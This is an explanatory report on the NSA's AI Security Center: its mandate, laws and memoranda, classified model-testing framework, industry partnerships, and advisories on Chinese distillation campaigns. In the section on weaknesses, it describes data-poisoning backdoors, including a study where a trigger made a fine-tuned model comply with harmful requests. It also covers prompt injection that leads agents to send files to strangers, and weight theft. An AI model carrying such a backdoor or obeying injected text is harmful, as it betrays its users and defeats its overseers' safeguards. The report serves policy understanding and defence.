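# The mission and stated priorities of the NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center

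## What the center is and where its mandate comes from

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center is part of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that conducts electronic eavesdropping, breaks codes and protects secret government networks. The center studies how a foreign government might steal, corrupt or trick AI systems, and what the people who run those systems can do about it. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center in September 2023, and Congress gave it a basis in law in December 2024. In October 2026 the agency renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center, because the Trump administration had made "super intelligence" its official term for all AI.

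### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA does signals intelligence and cybersecurity, which Army Gen. Joshua Rudd, director since March 2026, called the agency's "two core missions" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). Signals intelligence is foreign intelligence drawn from communications and other electronic signals. The agency's cybersecurity work centers on national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. It also covers the defense industrial base, the companies that design, make and maintain equipment and services for the US military. The director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, and so is responsible for defense, offense and espionage.

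The center is part of the NSA's cybersecurity work, but the argument for housing it at the agency depends on the NSA's spying. By listening to foreign intelligence services, the NSA may learn which AI systems they are targeting, and how, before the owners of those systems do. The NSA has described the center's goal in similar terms, saying it aims to "defend the Nation's AI through Intel-Driven collaboration" with companies, universities and other parts of government.

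### The announcement of September 2023

Nakasone announced the center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. The decision followed an internal study in which the NSA concluded that protecting AI models against thieves and saboteurs was a serious problem for national security, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The reasoning, quoted in Washington Technology's *NSA to stand up AI security center*, was that defense contractors and the owners of national security systems were buying and building AI into their work, and that adversaries, who were developing their own AI, would "begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied systems. The NSA later described the threat as current, writing on the center's page that adversaries "are using and testing tools" against AI, but it gave no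 example.

The center partly regrouped existing work. Clark (2023) wrote in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the Defense Department's news report, that it would consolidate the agency's various AI security activities. Nakasone put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for unclassified work with companies, and gave no date for full operation.

In the speech, Nakasone said the center would be the NSA's "focal point for leveraging foreign intelligence insights" on AI security. It would contribute to best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methods and risk frameworks to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. It would work with US industry, national laboratories, universities, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and "select foreign partners", and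 it would help companies protect their intellectual property. Clark opened the Defense Department's report by saying that the center would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems, but Nakasone is not quoted as claiming that much authority, and Congress did not later grant it.

Nakasone also defined AI security, in terms the center still uses, as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Each verb fits a known kind of attack. A model learns the wrong thing when someone plants material in its training data (data poisoning). It does the wrong thing when someone hides instructions in text it reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user (prompt injection). It reveals the wrong thing when someone coaxes out secrets it holds. Theft of the model itself fits the definition less neatly, and Nakasone addressed it separately,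 saying that the United States must also make sure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities".

### The three aims as they stand now

The NSA now summarizes the center's mission as three aims, which it calls tenets: to detect and counter vulnerabilities in AI systems, to build partnerships with industry and experts, and to develop and promote good security practices for AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base.

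The aims on partnerships and good practice come almost directly from Nakasone's 2023 speech. The aim now listed first has changed the most. In the speech, Nakasone spoke of the need to "build a robust understanding of AI vulnerabilities" and of foreign threats, but he did not list finding flaws in particular systems as a task. Detecting and countering such flaws is more active work. It requires access to the models, people who can attack them, and a way to get the flaws fixed.

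Evaluation methods and risk frameworks no longer appear by name in the center's headline aims, and no aim is devoted to protecting American AI from theft, which was half of what the 2023 study was about. These omissions may mean little, since the stated goal of defending "the Nation's AI" is broad enough to cover theft. But that phrase leaves the center's scope unclear, because the nation's AI includes every commercial chatbot, while the aim on good practice mentions only government systems and defense contractors.

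### What Congress ordered

The center had existed for over a year when Congress ordered the NSA's director to establish it. The order is in section 6504 of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), which passed as part of that year's defense authorization act. It gave the director 90 days to set up the center within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The center's assigned functions are to develop guidance "to prevent or mitigate counter-artificial intelligence techniques", to promote secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and the defense industrial base, and to perform any other functions the director considers appropriate.

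The act defines counter-artificial intelligence as techniques to extract information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or to learn how to manipulate it, "in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. Those three terms are standard in computer security. Confidentiality corresponds to Nakasone's "revealing", and integrity roughly to "learning" and "doing". The act adds availability, which means keeping a system running, and adjacent systems, which matter because an attacker may want a model only as a way into a connected database or network.

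An earlier Senate draft would have required much more. Its text is archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024). The draft's main feature was a research test bed, a secure computing environment where university and company researchers could study AI security at subsidized rates. They could have studied proprietary models there if the vendors agreed, and the NSA could have restricted what they published only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The enacted text includes none of this. The Senate Intelligence Committee has since tried to restore part of it in section 704 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which it reported on 20 May 2026.

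| Provision | Senate section 505 (2024 draft) | Section 6504 (law) | Section 704 (2026 bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance against counter-AI techniques | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Promoting secure adoption of AI | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Subsidized research test bed | Yes | No | Yes, with testing of models before release |
| Separate duty to arrange researchers' access to proprietary models, possibly through contract incentives | Yes | No | No |
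| Duty to coordinate with the civilian AI Safety Institute | Yes | No | No |
| Security guidance for vendors, based on the tests | No | No | Yes, voluntary for the vendor |
| Conditions for closing the center | None | Yes | Unchanged |

The omissions did not reduce the center's powers, since a director could still build a test bed under the open-ended clause. They removed the requirement to build one, and with it the outside researchers' means of access. That requirement was also the only part of the draft likely to produce public evidence about the center's work, because those researchers would have been largely free to publish.

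Section 6504 also covers the three aims unevenly. It states the aim of good security practice almost word for word, but implies partnerships only through the center's place in the NSA's office for working with companies. On detecting and countering vulnerabilities, it mentions only guidance against attacks. The director can pursue the last two aims under the open-ended clause, but could also drop them without breaking this law.

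Closing the center altogether is harder, because the act bars the director from doing so until three years after enactment, in late December 2027. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report giving the reasons, including the center's effectiveness and the competing uses for its resources. For the earliest permitted closure, that report would be due in June 2027.

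Section 704 would have the NSA run the test bed, as far as practicable, on infrastructure provided under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 AI order, even though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The drafters seem to have carried the passage over from the old section 505. The testing before release is new, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* highlights it in its short summary of the section. Section 701 of the bill would have the center run a three-year pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with AI companies that serve the military or the intelligence agencies.

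The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on 20 July that its own bill would "codify and expand" the center's role. Section 6504 had already put the center into statute, so the expansion is the part that would matter, but the committee's summary does not describe it. Congress tends to fold intelligence bills into the annual defense act, which often reaches the president only at the end of the year (CyberScoop, *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*). Neither chamber's plan for the center is likely to be settled before then.

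Presidents have also given the center work. National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024, assigned it several tasks, including classified testing of AI models. Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which includes an order to form partnerships.

### A new name and an unsettled home

The center's new name dates from the first weeks of October 2026. The administration adopted "super intelligence" on 29 September. On 1 October the website menu beside an NSA (2026) announcement on quantum-resistant encryption still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. By 20 October the NSA (2026) was issuing guidance under the name Super Intelligence Security Center. In the new name, "super intelligence" means AI of any kind, though outside the government it usually means a machine far more capable than any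 human. The change altered the words on the center's page but not the center's three aims. Section 6504 still has the old name, which only Congress can change.

The NSA is also changing its structure. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* on 13 September that Rudd was replacing the agency's directorates with five bodies, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the NSA did not respond to a request for comment. Rudd had told the workforce earlier that month and allowed 30 days to put the changes into effect. A former official expected the new bodies to be fully operational by January.

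The planned AI mission center is separate from the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The mission center would be one of the agency's five main divisions, while the security center is a unit two levels down, inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Matishak found it unclear what would become of the Collaboration Center. If it survives, the security center might move with it into the cybersecurity division; otherwise, the security center might go to the AI division, with a different boss and perhaps different priorities. However, Section 6504 places the security center within the Collaboration Center by name, so on a plain reading the NSA would need Congress to amend the act before moving it elsewhere.

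Little has been settled in public since. The website menu beside the NSA's 20 October release still lists the center, under its new name, as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and the center's own page also placed it there in November. This is some evidence that the office has survived, though websites are often updated late after a reorganization. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) reports that Nakasone, who now sits on the board of OpenAI, called the overhaul "probably necessary" at a conference on 6 October and said that the outcome would depend on how the agency carried it out. He was speaking about the NSA as a whole. There is some reason for his caution, since many current and former officials regard the agency's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, as a failure. That restructuring tried to merge the NSA's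 offensive and defensive sides, and the center needs those two sides to talk to each other.

### Leadership, staff and money

An April 2026 copy of the NSA's public leadership list names no head of the center. The nearest named official is Bruce Jones, one level up. The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts* reported that Jones, a career NSA technical and operational leader, would run the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. David Imbordino became permanent chief of the cybersecurity directorate, with Holly Baroody as deputy. Nextgov/FCW's *NSA taps three officials for top cybersecurity positions* (2026) reported the same appointments in June. Three months later, news came that Rudd was replacing the directorates, so this part of the chain of command may also be out of date.

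The size of the center's staff is not public, and its budget is secret by law. The 2025 act puts the sums for intelligence activities in a classified schedule, which the president may disclose only in narrow circumstances. In practice, the public sees total national intelligence spending but no breakdown by unit. The House bill would "significantly" increase funding for the use of advanced AI models in intelligence and cyber work, which is separate from funding for AI security. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) found no further specifics on funding in the unclassified text. The intelligence and appropriations committees of Congress see more, but in the same bill the House committee complains that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding is not documented in the budget papers it receives from agencies.

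## Finding and countering weaknesses in AI systems

The center's first aim is to detect and counter weaknesses in AI models. These are harder to pinpoint than most vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which are coding mistakes that a programmer can find and patch. A model's behavior comes from training on enormous amounts of data rather than from instructions written line by line, so there may be no single faulty line to correct. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* web page therefore describes protecting a system throughout its life, from the training data and training software to the finished model and its upkeep.

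### Learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model learns the wrong thing. This is relatively easy because developers collect much of their training data from the public web. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Routine testing can easily miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

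Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish.

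The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The researchers measured success by how much more improbable the text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

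The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor was more dangerous there, because the trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

The experiment falls well short of poisoning a commercial model. A model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones, gibberish is easy to teach, and a real attacker would have to get the documents past a developer's filters. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that size alone protects a model. Defenders can check where their data came from, filter out suspicious documents and test the model with odd phrases, though guessing an unknown trigger is mostly luck.

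An attacker can use prompt injection to make a finished model do the wrong thing without having access to its training. The attacker only needs to put text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. The model receives its user's instructions and the attacker's text in one stream, and it may not reliably tell them apart. Similarly, small deliberate changes to a picture or object can make an image-recognition system mistake one thing for another, which is a concern for military systems that identify vehicles.

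The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the model has access to. A chatbot might give a bad answer, while an AI agent, which can use tools and act on its own, might send files to a stranger. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in a comment to the government that this autonomy makes agents "uniquely challenging to secure" and that adversaries can reuse attacks that already work against conventional AI (FDD, 2026). Defenders can test an agent by planting hostile instructions and checking whether it follows them. They can also limit its permissions so that a successful attack does less harm, and log its actions so that the attack leaves a record.

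Revealing the wrong thing covers several kinds of loss. An attacker may extract private training data or hidden instructions by questioning a model repeatedly. In a distillation attack, the attacker collects large numbers of the model's answers and trains another model on them, which copies some of the original's abilities without a break-in. An attacker may also steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and run the model without the owner's safeguards. Stealing weights usually takes a break-in or a helpful insider. To spot distillation, defenders can watch for unusual volumes of questions across linked accounts, and to spot theft of weights, they can watch for unusual access to servers.

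None of these checks is final. In June 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST presented the proof as support for a security model in which defenders continuously monitor AI systems and update their protections.

### What foreign intelligence adds

AI companies and universities study all of these attacks, and a company knows its own model far better than an outside agency does. The NSA offers knowledge of the attackers. If its analysts learned that a foreign service was planting documents on certain websites or querying a model through certain accounts, they could tell the developer where to look. That would be especially valuable against a backdoor, where the defender's main problem is not knowing the trigger.

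The NSA says it brings "a hacker mindset to defense", will "preemptively intervene" and has decades of AI expertise. But it names no weakness that the center has found, no attack it has stopped and no system it has helped to repair. There are good reasons for this silence, since a published example could expose an intelligence source or embarrass a company that cooperated. Without examples, though, outsiders cannot tell how many flaws the center has fixed, or whether it has fixed any.

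The NSA's public warning about encryption in December 2026 came out of work with AI companies, but it does not fill the gap, because the flaws were in the mathematics of encryption and not in the AI systems that found them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the two companies said their unreleased models had discovered the weaknesses behind the warning. The companies will not publish their methods.

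### Measuring how well AI can hack

The encryption case is an example of measuring how well an AI system can hack, which people often confuse with the center's first aim, finding flaws in AI systems. Finding those flaws protects the system and its users, while measuring hacking ability protects everyone else. A model that resists every prompt injection might still be very good at hacking, and a model full of backdoors might be useless to a hacker. People probably confuse the two tasks because they involve similar expertise and the word "vulnerability" is used in both.

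The center's stated aim includes finding flaws in AI, but presidents have put more effort into having the NSA measure AI models' hacking ability. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, gave the agency, "acting through its AI Security Center", 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of AI models. The tests were to assess models' capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats" and how far misuse of AI could speed up offensive cyber operations. The memorandum evidently treated finding flaws in AI as a different job, since a separate passage directed the center and other agencies to publish unclassified guidance, where appropriate, on known AI vulnerabilities.

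NSM-25 also divided model testing among agencies. The civilian AI Safety Institute at NIST, now called CAISI, was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release, while the NSA was to handle classified cyber tests and the Energy Department was to handle nuclear risks. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy allowed.

This arrangement lasted about 19 months, until 5 June 2026, when the White House replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's public text does not renew the center's testing task, so the center no longer has a public presidential order to test models. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may renew the task. If it does not, the center could still test models under the open-ended clause in its founding law.

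### Executive Order 14409

Three days before replacing NSM-25, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order responded to concern about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had delayed the model's release and first shown a preview to 150 organizations and experts in cyber defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

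The order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

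A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get early access to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30-day window precedes release to the partners, which may come before publication, although Breaking Defense described it as 30 days before publication. An abandoned draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

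Taking part is voluntary. Section 3 ends by barring any reading that would authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. The order names the NSA director but not the center. The director could assign the work to the center, the planned AI mission center or another part of the agency.

The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the NSA and others, to find vulnerabilities in software in general and coordinate their repair. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

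Section 5(f) of NSPM-11 separately gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI in national security. The methods must cover maintaining "high-security AI systems" and checking that they meet requirements. This seems closer to finding flaws in the government's own AI than to measuring hacking ability, although "national security" testing could include either. Two White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some or all of them may never be published. Here too, the memorandum names the NSA director and not the center.

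### The framework in practice

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and decided not to publish it. The framework itself is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended White House briefings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either criterion. Government reviewers must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. These precautions matter because the review itself could expose the models to theft. The Congressional Research Service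 warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had commented on a draft, but that the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final text at an August meeting. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Sources also said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model.

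The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The order makes no such exception, because it covers models according to how well they can hack. Review before release would arguably matter more for a capable open model than for a closed one, because no one can recall the copies afterward. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observed that the exclusion would become harder to defend if open models approached the hacking ability of the best closed ones. However, a voluntary American review was never likely to attract Chinese developers, whose rapid advances had helped revive the debate over open models, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted.

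The government's influence may be much greater than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. The administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". It had also asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that might help break encryption, though it was unclear whether all of them complied. VandeHei likened the practice to "a secret regulatory regime".

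The account does not name its sources for these claims or the models involved, so it is hard to judge how often this happens or whether the companies had a choice. The Congressional Research Service had already mentioned another sign of pressure in July, when it wrote that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order's ban on mandatory licensing applies to what section 3 authorizes, and it does not stop officials from using other powers or pressuring a company informally. VandeHei writes about the NSA and says CAISI also receives the companies' reports, but he never mentions the AI Security Center.

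### The dispute over a secret threshold

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to the order on the day Trump signed it. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that a company could refuse to hand over its model but could not refuse the label. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the developer cannot see or contest, and shares its assessment only "as appropriate". A mistaken label is a nuisance if it leads only to an invitation to take part in the program, but if the NSA can in practice hold a model back, the developer needs some way to appeal.

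Hickok (2026), who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, pointed out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Smaller companies and outside researchers cannot know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. In drug approval and vehicle safety, by contrast, the government publishes at least some of its criteria and leaves records that courts or experts can later examine.

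Hickok also conceded the main argument for secrecy, that a public benchmark would let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold, or do so by accident if the training data included the test questions. The argument for having the NSA run the tests is its expertise. VandeHei wrote that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models in this way and to handle an encryption crisis. That is probably too strong, since CAISI already tests models before release, but the NSA does have classified knowledge of real hacking techniques that a civilian tester may lack.

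These arguments justify hiding the test questions, and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker reasons to hide the framework, which is unclassified and sets out procedures. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that secrecy would reduce public trust. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had previewed the rules for selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that know little about the review may decline to join, so secrecy may also defeat the program's purpose.

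The advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court over a records request, and the government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to check the NSA's work without publishing the benchmark. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the final decisions. The assessors would be independent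 of the AI companies but would still depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical errors in the benchmark, but they would have less standing to object if officials slowed a model for reasons outside the formal process.

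## Working with companies, universities and allies

Private companies own the most advanced AI models in the United States, so the center can do little to protect those models unless the companies cooperate. That is largely why Nakasone put the AI center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Morgan Adamski, then the Collaboration Center's director, said in an *On Point* interview for AFCEA, a military communications association, that the office had "already built a lot of these industry partnerships".

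### The model: services for defense contractors

The Collaboration Center built many of those relationships by offering free security services. Any company with an active Defense Department contract or subcontract, or with access to the department's non-public information, can sign up at the department's expense, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. One service blocks connections to malicious web addresses. In another, NSA staff look for weak points in the equipment a company has exposed to the internet and send back a ranked list of problems. A third gives small businesses an AI tool that runs practice break-ins on their internal networks. The fourth is a secure channel through which the NSA sends non-public warnings to a company's security analysts, who can reply with questions and findings.

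The NSA gets information in return. The address-blocking service records what contractors' computers try to reach, and the NSA analyzes these records for signs of state-backed attacks. The agency put the volume at 70 million lookups a day. Contractors do not have to report incidents to the Collaboration Center, although their contracts may require them to report elsewhere. Some companies volunteer a great deal of information. Adamski cited the satellite company Viasat, which shared technical evidence of an attack on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. The evidence helped the NSA understand the attack, which the White House later blamed on Russia.

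Kristina Walter, Adamski's successor, told The Washington Times (2024) that the Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies but was seeking "quality over quantity" in AI. It wanted to work with a few large developers, which Walter would not name, whose work mattered most to national security. The NSA would tell these companies what it knew about foreign governments attacking or misusing AI, and the companies would use the information to disrupt that activity. Walter also planned to publish advisories jointly with them.

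### What section 4(c) orders

Section 4(c) is the only passage in the public text of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, that names the center. It gave the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director, "through the AI Security Center", 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The purpose is to help secure the most advanced American AI, including from distillation attacks. The partnerships may include:

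- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, which are practice attacks on an AI system
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone
- better physical and digital security for data centers
- technical support similar to what defense contractors receive

The last item would let the NSA give an AI company without a defense contract the kind of help it gives defense contractors. Vetting is probably the most delicate item. An employee with access to a model's weights can steal them more easily than most outside hackers could, and the government has information about foreign efforts to recruit insiders that companies lack. But AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and some staff will not want an intelligence agency helping decide whom their employer trusts.

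The memorandum introduces the whole list with "may", so the agencies could comply by doing only one of these things. Section 4(c) also does not require them to announce the partnerships, name the companies or report to the White House, though other sections do require agencies to submit their work for review.

The deadline fell on 3 October 2026. The agencies could meet it without telling anyone, so public silence would not show that they had missed it. In the center's release of 20 October, the NSA announced joint guidance with other agencies on AI incidents, which does not indicate a company partnership. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in the last week before the deadline, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, not NSA help against spies.

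### Why distillation is hard to stop

Distillation is difficult to police because a single request from an attacker, such as to write code or solve a problem, may look just like one from a paying customer. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A company therefore has to infer a request's purpose from the user's identity and pattern of use, both of which an attacker can disguise.

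According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer using automated tools could easily exceed.

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction. According to the agencies, the companies buy access through resellers that hide who the user is and through proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get around geographic restrictions. They also said that the companies share premium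 subscriptions among teams of developers, and that their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

The agencies recommended watching for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. They also advised companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026) explained in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that a company would do this only when highly confident that a request was malicious, and would not tell the user. This has an advantage over blocking because a blocked attacker simply opens another account, while one who doesn't notice the change may train a model on spoiled data. But the advisory also describes Chinese companies testing the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, and a company that wrongly suspected an honest customer would be secretly giving them bad answers.

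The government could help most by sharing information. If an attacker spreads its requests across several providers, each provider sees only some of them, and the NSA may know from foreign intelligence who is behind a particular proxy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already promised in April to share information about distillation with AI companies, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. However, companies were ahead of the government in naming suspects. OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

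Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless with the dates. The error does not undermine the general accusation, which the American companies had made independently, but it does reflect poorly on the precision of the government's warnings.

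The advisory is also weak evidence of the center's own work, because it lists the NSA, not the center, as an author. Other agencies may take on part of the job. An October article, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), describes a bill that would have NIST develop guidance against distillation.

### "All the models"

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, speaking for the agency as a whole, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that Kosiba did not identify the companies in discussions with the agency or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. "Access" could mean several things, which would place very different demands on a company.

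The NSA may want to use a company's model in its own work, as a customer. NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The company might provide the model as an online service or install a copy on a government network.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities may require access before release, as under Executive Order 14409. The NSA may not always need its own arrangement for that access, because CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that allow evaluation before release, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The NSA also belongs to a CAISI-led taskforce in which agencies work together to test AI for national security risks. NIST counted more than ten participating agencies by May 2026.

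Section 4(c) is meant to help companies protect themselves, which may not require access to the model. The NSA would be more interested in server logs, suspicious accounts and the layout of a data center. A company might be more reluctant to share these with an intelligence agency than to sell it a subscription.

In practice, the same few companies will face all of these requests at once, from a government that is also a major customer. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, described the security partnerships as one way the government gains leverage over firms whose technology it cannot build itself. The government offers contracts and help against threats, and can terminate the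 contracts of companies that resist its terms. On this view, a company may be "willing" partly because refusing would be expensive.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how difficult working with companies can become. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop two contractual limits that barred their use in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

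The courts have split over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

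The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's technology anyway. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the agency had obtained exceptions and was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally. NSA staff were using the model to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

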